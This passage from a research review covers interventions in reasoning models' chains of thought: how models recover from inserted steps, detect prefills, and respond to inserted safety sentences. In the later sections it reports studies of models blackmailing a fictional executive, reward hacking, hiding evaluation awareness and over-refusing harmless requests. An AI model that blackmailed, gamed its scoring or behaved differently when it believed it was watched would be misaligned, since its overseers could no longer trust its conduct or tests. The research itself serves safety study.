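| Correct step (benign) | A sound next step written by a non-reasoning model |
| Paraphrase (benign) | The whole chain so far, reworded with the same meaning |
| Random characters (neutral) | The latest step, made unreadable by stray characters |
| Wikipedia text (neutral) | A random encyclopedia paragraph in place of the latest step |
| Wrong step (adversarial) | A step with bad arithmetic or logic |
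| False fact (adversarial) | An invented mathematical statement |
| Unrelated chain (adversarial) | The opening of a chain of thought on another topic |

A model counts as majority robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. Most models scored close to 100% on most of the changes. QwQ-32B and LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

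This score is quite forgiving. If each continuation has a chance $a$ of being right, the chance of getting at least five right out of eight is

$$\sum_{K=5}^{8}\binom{8}{K}\,a^{K}(1-a)^{8-K}$$

This is 99.96% for $a = 0.95$ and 97.9% for $a = 0.85$. A disturbance could therefore triple a model's error rate, from 5% to 15%, while hardly affecting the score. The problems were also within every model's ability, and a model may be much worse at spotting a wrong step in a problem it can barely solve.

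In one example of recovery, R1-Qwen-14B was working on a problem about a two-digit number when a passage about slavery was inserted into its thinking. It wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the problem was about a number, and returned to it. After a false fact about multiplying by 9 was inserted, it went back to the wording of the problem and set up the right equation. It also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, then tried the step on an example and accepted it.

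That may be why these models rejected false facts while the models in the Volvo experiments accepted them. A maths problem gives conditions against which the model can check an inserted claim. Nothing in a question about the Volvo 850 contradicts the claim that Volvo is Italian, so the model can check that claim only against what it learned in training.

Recovery from a disturbed reasoning chain depended much more on which model continued the chain than on which model had started it. Von Recum and colleagues stopped chains 30% of the way through, disturbed them, and sometimes gave them to a different model to finish. QwQ-32B was majority robust on 99.3% of problems when it continued its own chains and 97.1% when it continued the 1.5B model's. The 1.5B model was majority robust on 65.3% of problems with its own chains and 67.1% with QwQ-32B's, so starting from the larger model's reasoning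 helped it very little.

### Doubt and the cost of recovery

The models expressed more doubt after most of the changes. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences did. The share jumped after neutral and adversarial changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. This share was slightly higher in chains that reached the right answer.

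Recovery also used extra tokens. This table shows the change in thinking length relative to the original chain, excluding the inserted text.

| Model | Correct step | Paraphrase | Wikipedia text | Wrong step | Unrelated chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | −37% | +665% | +32% | +146% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0% | −60% | +124% | +9% | +21% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | +1% | −62% | +54% | +10% | +22% |
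| QwQ-32B | +8% | −44% | +167% | +16% | +35% |
| Nemotron-8B | +9% | +238% | +158% | +18% | +74% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +404% | +331% | +625% | +390% | +441% |

The irrelevant Wikipedia text lengthened the model's thinking far more than a wrong step did. Losing the step it replaced can't be the main reason, because making that step unreadable with random characters lengthened QwQ-32B's thinking by only 6%. Perhaps the model tries to follow a readable paragraph but can ignore gibberish at once.

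Paraphrasing kept the meaning, yet it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change and shortened the thinking by about 60% in three models. Von Recum and colleagues think this is because the rewriting removed expressions of doubt. Only 6.8% of the sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. As a result, they presumably checked less and stopped too early.

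Nemotron-8B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus did the opposite. Paraphrasing made their thinking more than three times as long, which was enough to turn the average across all nine models into a 28% increase. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote far more after every change, including the harmless ones, so restarting it partway through its reasoning may be enough to make it write more. A control that restarts a model without changing anything would show how much of each figure comes from the restart.

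A paraphrase changes the doubts and also puts the chain into another model's style. A better test of the explanation would keep the doubts and reword everything else. Von Recum and colleagues tried adding doubt back by appending "Wait" right after each disturbance. The table shows the change in majority robustness on the logic problems, in percentage points averaged over the models.

| Change | "Wait" after a change at 10% | "Wait" after a change at 90% |
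|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chain | +20.5 | +6.7 |
| Wikipedia text | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| Paraphrase | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Random characters | +2.2 | +0.7 |
| False fact | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Wrong step | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Correct step | +0.6 | +0.1 |

"Wait" helped most after an unrelated chain, which reads like ordinary thinking, so the model tends to continue it. It helped little after wrong steps, and hardly at all with QwQ-32B, which recovered well without it. The three-point gain after an early paraphrase modestly supports the doubt explanation. "Wait" did better here than in most budget-forcing results, probably because it always appeared just after something had gone wrong.

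### Resisting help as well as harm

Inserted sentences aren't labeled as attacks or hints, so a model's habit of checking every unfamiliar sentence, which protects it from wrong steps, could also make it discard useful corrections. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, measured both reactions in 15 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters.

The first test, recoverability, takes a question the model can answer and keeps the model's own reasoning up to some point. It then adds the first fifth of the same model's reasoning on a *different* question. If the model simply continues from there, it will answer the wrong question. On maths questions that all 15 models had solved in eight attempts out of eight, they recovered 74.9% of the time on average, compared with 59.1% on similar coding questions.

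These scores are lower than those in von Recum and colleagues' tests. The distraction here is much longer, a fifth of a whole chain instead of one step, and is in the model's own style. Li and Goyal also score individual answers, which is stricter than requiring five out of eight.

The second test, guidability, uses questions that the model solved at most once in eight attempts. The model's thinking starts with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's reasoning chain, and the model has to complete the reasoning. Li and Goyal ran this test on the ten weaker models, because the other five solved nearly every question without help.

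The table shows some of the maths results. The guidability figures use a different set of hard questions for each model.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Recovered from distraction | Solved with guidance | Guidance already contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1% | 81.4% | 35.0% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 29.9% | 18.0% |
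| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 21.5% | 10.2% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 22.5% | 11.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested | not tested |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | not tested | not tested |

A model's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict how well it recovered. AM-Thinking-32B was the best of the 15 models at maths but the second worst at recovering, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovered. This differs from von Recum and colleagues' finding that larger models are more robust, though they tested a different set of models that did not include AM-Thinking-32B.

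Guidance helped very little. On the hard maths questions that the ten models had in common, none solved more than 9.2%. On each model's own questions, the average was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the guiding texts already contained the right answer. Some of the remaining successes would have happened without guidance, because the model could already solve some of the questions one time in eight. Qwen3-1.7B learned to reason partly from the output of Qwen3-235B, but that model's guidance helped it no more than the others' did.

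A model can have low guidability without resisting the guidance. For example, a small model may accept every step of a stronger model's derivation and still be unable to finish it. Resistance is clearer in the cases where the guiding text contained the right answer, but the model rejected it and followed a wrong path. The answer was already in the model's thinking, but the model didn't recognise it as right.

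The models that recovered best from bad inserted reasoning did not clearly gain less from good inserted reasoning, as they should have if resisting the two were the same trait. Across the ten models with both scores on shared maths questions, the correlation between recoverability and guidability is about −0.25, or about 0.07 without LIMO-32B. Robustness could plausibly make a model reject good advice in any one insertion, but these figures don't show a general trade-off.

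Training affects both recoverability and guidability. Li and Goyal fine-tuned small models on correct reasoning chains from three teachers. The students of AM-Thinking-32B were worse at recovering than those of QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, though they did about as well on maths, so a weakness can pass from teacher to student through examples that contain no wrong answers. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap, raising recoverability by 15.3 to 28.9 points and guidability by about 8. Li and Goyal suspect it helped because it exposes the model to its own failures and rewards it for recovering, whereas the teachers' examples show only success.

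Distractions did the most damage at the start of the thinking, before the model had written anything. When Li and Goyal let each model keep its first paragraph, which usually only restates the question, recoverability rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. The restatement seems to give the model something to return to. Inserted instructions also worked best at the start in Tong Wu and colleagues' tests, so models may be easiest to influence at that point.

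### Handwritten edits and the model's own alternatives

*Thought Branches* measures a sentence's effect by cutting the chain just before it, generating 100 continuations, and comparing the distribution of outcomes with the distribution when the sentence is present. Macar and colleagues did this for every sentence in 20 chains from each of four models, using chains in which the model had decided to blackmail the fictional executive.

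They measure the importance of sentence $S_i$ as

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of outcomes with the original sentence in place, and $p(A')$ is the distribution when the model wrote a replacement $T_i$ with a different meaning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. With only two outcomes and natural logarithms, a fall in blackmail from 80% to 50% gives

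$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

while a fall of two or three percentage points gives about 0.002.

This measure misses cases where the model replaces a deleted idea but brings it back a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever similar content reappeared. They define an idea's resilience as the number of rounds it survives, and they recalculated importance using only the chains in which the idea no longer appeared anywhere. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove and had higher importance.

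Resampling can also add an idea. To make the model express doubt at some point, Macar and colleagues sampled many possible next sentences from it and kept those close in meaning to doubt. They compared these with off-policy sentences, such as handwritten ones. Only the resampled sentences had a large effect on blackmail, at both influential and random positions.

They also looked at the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see what the model did next. In the cases missing from this table, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but continued with its original plan.

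| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, but they hardly changed the outcome. The model must often have briefly followed the doubt they raised, then returned to blackmail. A change of plan also isn't always an improvement. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model's reasoning moved from the executive's passcode to using his affair to get him removed.

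Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to error correction. They write in their conference slides that text the model wouldn't have written leads it to ignore or overwrite the earlier step as "not me" or "not relevant". "Not relevant" seems the safer explanation because the model's calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so any advantage of resampled text must come from its wording. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" referred to the model's guess that someone else might have the passcode. "But I'm not sure", which came from another chain, could fit anywhere and gives the model little to reconsider.

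A sentence can be likely without being relevant in this way. Macar and colleagues let an agent write insertions with access to the model's token probabilities, but the results were still weaker than those from resampling.

Resampling is limited to thoughts that the model sometimes has. If the model expresses an ethical concern in one of every 200 samples, the operator needs about 200 samples to get one. A fact that the model doesn't know will never appear. Handwritten text can contain anything. It also seems to work better in maths, where the model ignored it in only 9.2% of cases, less often than it ignored resampled text. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

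### Whether models notice

A model that writes "Wait, that's not right" has detected a problem in the text, but not necessarily that someone else wrote it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the chains of thought from four large open models (gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B), warned the models that someone might have changed their thinking, and asked whether anyone had.

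The models were only a little better than chance at spotting edits to their own chains of thought, and in early tests without a warning they were no better than chance. Even when the second half of the chain was missing, most results on science and general knowledge questions were not significantly above 50%. The models were about as good at spotting edits to another model's chain, which suggests they were looking for strange reasoning rather than recognising their own style.

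When told that their chain contained an edit and asked to find it, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on general knowledge questions. They located a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent of cases. Paraphrasing, which lowered accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' tests, is therefore also one of the hardest edits for a model to find.

Models can also react to an edit without identifying it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models were writing their answers. The models' next tokens became less predictable in every case, and one model wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. But fewer than 0.1% of the replies said that a word had been substituted. Some models apologised for a typo, claimed to have been joking or blamed the user's question. Strange text is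 harder to continue whoever wrote it, so the loss of predictability isn't evidence of hidden awareness. The test also covered only answers, not reasoning.

Anthropic's models may judge whether they intended a word partly by consulting their earlier activations, not only the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a Claude model's answer, and on the next turn the model disowned it as an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. If reasoning works the same way, an operator could make a model more likely to accept an inserted thought by steering the activations before it.

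### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied both reactions in June 2026. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from text that someone has inserted or changed. Safety tests often use prefills to see what a model would do after a bad start, but a model that recognises the prefill may behave differently than if it had written the bad start itself.

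Andy Wang and colleagues used trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, because a model might reject harmful prefills just for being harmful, which would confound the measurement. They kept only questions on which a model gave the same preference across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option as thinking, as the first words of the answer, or as an earlier reply in the conversation.

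A model was counted as *resisting* if its final answer didn't follow the inserted text. It was counted as *detecting* the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it said that some of its earlier text wasn't its own. It had to answer that question without reasoning first.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were, and never flagged text that was really its own. This gives a balanced accuracy, the average of its success on inserted and genuine text, of up to

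$$\frac{0.35 + 1.00}{2} \approx 68\%$$

where guessing would give 50%. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing.

Opus 4.5 resisted much more often than it detected. The table shows how it responded to inserted thinking.

| | Resisted | Followed the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected** | 24% | 11% |
| **Did not detect** | 25% | 40% |

In half of the cases where it resisted, it didn't identify the text as foreign when asked. It usually returned to its usual choice, either after a word such as "actually" or "honestly" or without comment. By contrast, when the insertion was the first words of an answer, Opus 4.5 detected it but followed it in 28% of cases, and resisted without detecting it in 12%. Across all the models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

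To find out why, Andy Wang and colleagues varied the style and the stance of the inserted text separately. They had other models reword each insertion while keeping its arguments, and they compared insertions that supported the model's preference with ones that opposed it. For Opus 4.5, another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, while opposing the model's preference multiplied them by only 1.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by 4.7 would raise a 10% detection rate to about 34%.

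The pattern was reversed for resistance. An opposing preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while foreign wording had no clear effect. All eight models resisted opposing text much more than text that agreed with them. The effect of style on detection was less consistent across models. It was strong in the three Claude models but absent in Gemini 3 Flash.

Detecting an insertion and resisting it require different information. To detect one, the model has to compare the text with how it normally writes, but it can resist one without detecting it, just by returning to the reasoning it was more likely to produce. An operator who imitates the model's style may therefore escape detection and still fail to change the outcome. Detection did fall when researchers made the insertions imitate examples of the model's own writing.

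The figures for inserted thinking are less reliable evidence about real chains of thought than the other figures. Outsiders can't write in Claude's hidden thinking, so the experimenters opened a visible thinking tag inside the ordinary answer. When they let Opus 4.5 explain its verdicts, 97% of its explanations for these cases mentioned an odd structure, mainly the tag, which the model rarely writes in reply to a casual question. Napa and colleagues edited real chains, and their weaker detection results are probably a better guide for open models.

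Models also respond to cues unrelated to authorship. In coding transcripts, GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to another model's messages, and removing the tags changed the results. In a safety test where earlier turns described seriously harmful actions, Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the transcripts. This test had no control, because the researchers couldn't easily get the model to behave that way itself.

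The modest detection rates are a lower bound. When Opus 4.5 could reason before giving its verdict, its balanced accuracy on inserted thinking rose to 96%. A warning in the system prompt, before the model had answered anything, raised its resistance by 17 to 45 points and its detection by 24 to 28 points. In the test with an earlier reply, the warning also made the model abandon its own genuine position more often, in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

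Models almost never mention an insertion unless they are asked about it or warned. Andy Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the change unprompted, and they rarely did so. An operator therefore can't take silence as a sign that a model accepted the inserted text, and has to check what the model does next.

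## Using interventions to make behaviour safer

Thinking Intervention had its largest effects in safety tests, where the inserted text contained nothing specific about the request. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* used two sets of requests. XSTest contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. SORRY-Bench contains 450 harmful requests, ten from each of 45 categories. In both tests, the model's thinking began with a remark that the user had asked for this, followed by "I am a helpful, respectful and honest assistant."

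### One opening sentence

With a plain prompt, the R1-distilled Qwen models answered practically every harmless request on XSTest but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. Adding the opening sentence raised refusals by about 40 points, or about 80 of the 200 harmful requests. Compliance with harmless requests fell by less than 2 points for the 14B and 32B models, or at most five of the 250 requests. It fell further for the 7B model, probably because smaller models are worse at telling a harmless request that sounds dangerous from a harmful one.

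On SORRY-Bench, the sentence raised the R1 models' refusal rates by 10 to 25 percentage points. With both the sentence and a safety prompt from Llama 2, the 32B model refused about 87% of requests, nearly 20 points more than with the prompt alone.

This kind of sentence also seems to work much better in the thinking than in the prompt. A reminder in the prompt to act responsibly brought the 32B model's XSTest refusals to roughly 40%, and adding the sentence to its thinking brought them to 70%. On the instruction-following tests, the thinking's advantage was only a point or two. The safety comparison is less clean, though, because the reminder and the inserted sentence had different wording, and no condition inserted a neutral sentence.

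The XSTest score counts only full refusals, so a refusal rate under 20% doesn't mean that the models gave dangerous help the rest of the time. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that only 33.5% of the 7B model's answers to XSTest's harmful requests contained a typical refusal phrase, but a safety classifier judged 75% of all the answers safe.

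### The price in harmless requests

An intervention can raise refusals by making the model more cautious about everything or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for the same problem in human judgement, separates the two with a measure called $d'$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless requests it fails to answer fully, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. If a model only becomes more cautious, $H$ and $F$ both rise and $d'$ stays the same.

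The table applies this to the approximate XSTest figures that Tong Wu and colleagues give for the 32B model.

| Prompt and position of the sentence | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests not fully answered | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to be responsible; sentence later in the thinking | 50% | 2% | 2.1 |
| Reminder to be responsible; sentence at the start | 70% | 4% | 2.3 |
| Instruction to put safety first; sentence at the start | 75% | 5% | 2.3 |

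The three values of $d'$ are nearly the same, so these setups differ mostly in how cautious the model is. The plain prompt can't be compared this way, because the model failed on so few harmless requests that one or two more failures would change $d'$ a lot.

A longer sentence made the trade-off worse. It contained a promise not to produce harmful or misleading content and a statement that the model needed to check how dangerous the request was. Compared with the short sentence, it raised refusals of harmful requests by about 10 percentage points and lowered compliance with harmless ones by more than 10. If the model refuses about 60% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones with the short sentence, it refuses about 70% and 12% with the long one, and $d'$, which measures how well it tells the two apart, falls from 2.3 to 1.7.

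The trade-off also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, the short sentence would stop 40 more harmful answers and withhold up to 198 harmless ones. Making it longer would stop another 10 harmful answers and withhold another 990 harmless ones. These figures overstate how many harmless answers would be withheld in ordinary use, because XSTest's harmless requests are deliberately tricky. But a test that contains only harmful requests can't measure withheld harmless answers, so it can make a bad intervention look good. On SORRY-Bench, which is such a test, the longer sentence improved refusals by 3 to 10 points.

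One baseline in *ThinkSafe* (2026) fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests after a fixed thought, with no reasoning about the particular request. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, then refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless requests.

### Position, person and a helper model

The same sentence had less effect in the middle or at the end of the thinking, where refusal rates on SORRY-Bench were 10 to 20 points lower than with the sentence at the start. Tong Wu and colleagues think that a chain of thought becomes harder to redirect the longer it has gone in one direction.

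Changing "I am" to "You are" made little difference. Results on XSTest changed by less than 3 points, and refusals on SORRY-Bench fell by 0.2 to 3.8 points. In one example, the model continued in the second person with "You can't comply with this request", then switched back to "I" in the next sentence.

They also had a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrite the 32B model's thinking to remove anything harmful. On XSTest, this did better than the fixed sentence only when the prompt was plain. With the three safety prompts, the fixed sentence produced more refusals of harmful requests and more answers to harmless ones. The fixed sentence also scored higher on SORRY-Bench, by less than 3 points. A 7B model may be too small to test the idea fairly.

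### Warnings that respond to the thinking

A fixed opening sentence also affects requests that need no warning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a defence that intervenes only when a step in the model's thinking appears unsafe. A safety classifier scores each step. If the score falls below a threshold, the software rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and has the model write the step again.

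They tested it on small open models that reason about images as well as text, using requests disguised to get past safety training. The table shows averages over five models.

| Defence | Harmful outputs | Accuracy on visual maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| No thinking | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Shortened thinking | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

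Removing or shortening the thinking improved safety a little but lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points. Adding "Wait, think safely" brought the thinking above the safety threshold, while "Wait, think again", which is close to what budget forcing adds, left it below. The second phrase serves as a neutral-text control, which the tests with an opening sentence lacked. The comparison suggests that the mention of safety made the thinking safer, not the interruption.

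Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using samples from the four benchmarks they tested it on, so their results may overstate how well it works. Visual maths problems are also a weak test of over-refusal, because few of them sound dangerous.

SafeRemind, a method from Kim and colleagues, inserts a question about whether the request is harmful when the model is unusually certain of its next token (low entropy) at the end of a line. Prompt Intervention, described earlier, acts when the model is uncertain. Kim and colleagues found that models questioned the safety of a request more often in chains that ended safely, and that these questions tended to follow moments of low entropy (1.30 on average, compared with 1.45 to 1.55 before other kinds of text). They take low entropy as a sign that the model has settled on a course and needs a prompt to reconsider it.

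That explanation is speculative, but the method worked on weakly protected models. On XSTest's harmful requests, the classifier judged 96.5% of the 7B R1 model's answers safe, up from 75%, and 99% of an 8B model's, up from 76.5%. With fine-tuning on safety examples instead, the shares were 82.5% and 87%.

### Why a well-trained model gains less

All the large gains so far come from models with weak safety training. QwQ-32B was safer to begin with, and the opening sentence raised its XSTest refusals by only about 10 points. Tong Wu and colleagues also tested STAR1-32B, a version of the 32B R1 model fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety guidelines. Its scores rose by 3 to 5 points on XSTest and 0.2 to 1.8 points on SORRY-Bench.

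Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a model already refuses a share $p$ of harmful requests, and the sentence makes it refuse a fraction $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{gain} = f\,(1-p)$$

With $f = 0.5$, a model that starts at 20% gains 40 points and one that starts at 90% gains 5. The sentence fixes half of the failures in both cases, but the second model has fewer to fix.

The fraction $f$ probably falls too, because the requests that still get past a well-trained model are the hard ones, and a general statement about being a good assistant doesn't help it recognise them. Such a model may also write a similar thought on its own, which makes the inserted one redundant.

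A sentence might work so well on a weak model because it restores an earlier habit of refusing harmful requests. If so, it should help less on models that still have the habit. R1-Onevision, one of the models protected by SafeThink, gave harmful outputs in 69.1% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 19.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, the model it is based on. SafeThink reduced R1-Onevision's rate to 5.7%, which suggests that training for reasoning had weakened the habit without erasing it.

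The most relevant recent test is *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026). Existing methods that intervene while the model is running either did little or reduced harmful answers by making the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The test covered Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b, with 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. The harmful requests were harder than usual because the models did almost perfectly on the standard ones.

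They also looked at when these models decide. A simple classifier that read the activations at the first thinking token scored a request that the model would refuse above one that it would answer 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. They then cut chains of thought at various points, sampled eight answers from each, and measured how much the answers varied:

$$4q(1-q)$$

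where $q$ is the share of refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After only 20% of the thinking, the average was below 0.2, and a split of 95 to 5 gives 0.19. Turning thinking on at all left the majority decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, and improved no model on both harmful and harmless ones.

These results come from models running without intervention, so they don't prove that an inserted sentence can't change the outcome. They do suggest that a model's response to a request is mostly determined before a late intervention, which fits the weaker results for sentences inserted in the middle and at the end. The four models are small and date from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of safety sentences on the strongest models of 2026, which probably have even less room to improve on simple harmful requests.

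### Blackmail, reward hacking and awareness of being tested

Deciding whether to refuse a harmful request is fairly simple, because the harm is visible in the prompt. But an agent may also come across a chance to misbehave partway through a task. A study posted on the forum LessWrong compared three ways of editing the model's thinking when this happens.

- **Substitution** watches for chosen phrases, cuts the thinking where one appears, and puts in a fixed replacement.
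- **Random insertion** adds the same fixed text at random points, whatever the model is writing.
- **Resampling** watches for the same phrases and regenerates the passage, up to ten times, until the phrase is gone.

One setting used DeepSeek-R1 in the blackmail scenario from *Thought Branches*, where the phrases to catch included "leverage" and "pressure". Another was reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. The phrases there included "cheat" and the name of a file containing the expected outputs.

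The last setting concerned evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use, so testers may want it to reason as though it had real users. The study used a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron that other researchers had trained to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) when it believes it is being tested. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, by Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, explains that such a model is useful because its visible habit reveals the belief even if its thinking never mentions it. In one run, Nemotron wrote "Wait, but" and began to conclude that it was in an evaluation. The software replaced those words with a statement that this was clearly deployment, and the model wrote its code without type hints.

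Random insertion worked best for blackmail and evaluation awareness, and substitution worked best for reward hacking. Resampling didn't help with any of the three, even when more interventions were allowed. Editing the thinking also improved on a prompt the researchers had optimised by trying several versions.

Inserting text at random surprisingly beat inserting it at the right moment, but the comparison was tilted in its favour. Substitution acts only when a listed phrase appears, so it misses the same idea in other words, while random insertion nearly always used its full allowance. Some of random insertion's lead may therefore come from inserting more text. Substitution probably did well on reward hacking because a word like "cheat" is a much better sign of reward hacking than "However" is of evaluation awareness. The study had no control that inserted neutral text.

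### Why resampling failed here

Macar and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with resampling working far better than handwritten text in their tests. The task can't explain the difference, because both studies used the blackmail scenario. Both also included a version of DeepSeek-R1.

The two studies use the word "resampling" for different procedures. The LessWrong study *rejects* passages that contain a bad phrase and accepts anything else. Macar and colleagues *select* sentences that express a wanted idea, such as doubt or an ethical concern. Let $P(g)$ be the chance that the model's next passage contains the good idea and $P(b)$ the chance that it contains a bad phrase, and suppose that no passage contains both. Rejecting the bad phrase gives

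$$P(g \mid \text{no } b) = \frac{P(g)}{1-P(b)}$$

If 5% of passages contain the good idea and 50% contain the bad phrase, rejecting passages with the bad phrase raises the share with the good idea to 10%, while selecting passages for the good idea raises it to 100%. The other 90% of passages that survive rejection may well express the same plan without the word "leverage".

Other experiments also show that rejecting samples that contain certain words leaves much of the behaviour in place. A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute used a closely related Nemotron model that wrote type hints in about 70% of evaluations and 12% of ordinary uses. When the researcher resampled the thinking until it no longer mentioned an evaluation, the model still wrote type hints about half the time. Telling the model not to think at all reduced this to 25%. Apparently, the thinking can lead the model to write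 type hints without mentioning an evaluation, for instance by focusing on professional coding standards.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams removed every detected mention in the same way. The gap in type hints between evaluation and ordinary use was still 7.0 points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

Selection, as mentioned earlier, can only find thoughts that the model sometimes has. If a share $\rho$ of next steps are safe, the chance of finding at least one among $k$ samples is

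$$1-(1-\rho)^k$$

With 20 samples, this probability is 99% for $\rho = 0.2$ but only 18% for $\rho = 0.01$. Ghosal and colleagues ran into this problem when they sampled up to 20 next steps from models under attack and even the safest stayed below their safety threshold. After they inserted "Wait, think safely", two samples were enough. Selection may therefore work better for a model whose reasoning already includes objections to blackmail than for one whose next steps almost all lead to a harmful answer.

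Repetition is a likely explanation for the disagreement about handwritten text. Macar and colleagues' models often followed a handwritten sentence briefly before going back to blackmail, and repeated text can interrupt each return. Macar and colleagues also worked only from chains that had already ended in blackmail, which are presumably harder to turn around than an average run.

The wording may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* inserted sentences about being tested into Qwen3-32B's thinking, and 10 of 11 shifted its compliance in the predicted direction. Compliance was much higher with a thought that the user was testing the model's ability to follow instructions than with a thought that the user was testing its boundaries. Handwritten text can therefore change a model's compliance, but two sentences on the same subject can shift it in opposite directions.

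### At the start or throughout?

Tong Wu and colleagues got their best results from one sentence at the start, while the LessWrong study got its best results from text inserted at random points throughout the chain. These results conflict less than they seem to, because neither study compared the two methods. Tong Wu and colleagues only compared a single early insertion with a single late one.

Random insertion also begins quite early. In its main experiments, the software inserted text after each word with probability 0.0067, so the average gap was

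$$\frac{1}{0.0067} \approx 150 \text{ words}$$

or about 9% of a chain. If it was allowed three insertions and stopped after the third, that one would come about 27% of the way through on average. With a small allowance, "random" insertion is therefore mostly early, repeated insertion.

The best time to intervene probably depends mostly on the task. A model can assess whether a request is harmful as soon as it has read it, and Ghosal and colleagues found that intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. In the blackmail scenario, the model forms its plan while working out what it could do with the emails, and in reward hacking it may consider cheating only after an honest attempt fails. Adding a sentence at the start is the sensible first choice for harmful requests. For long tasks it makes sense to repeat the reminder, though operators would have to test how often, because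 current evidence doesn't establish this.

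## The chain of thought as evidence after intervention, and who may intervene

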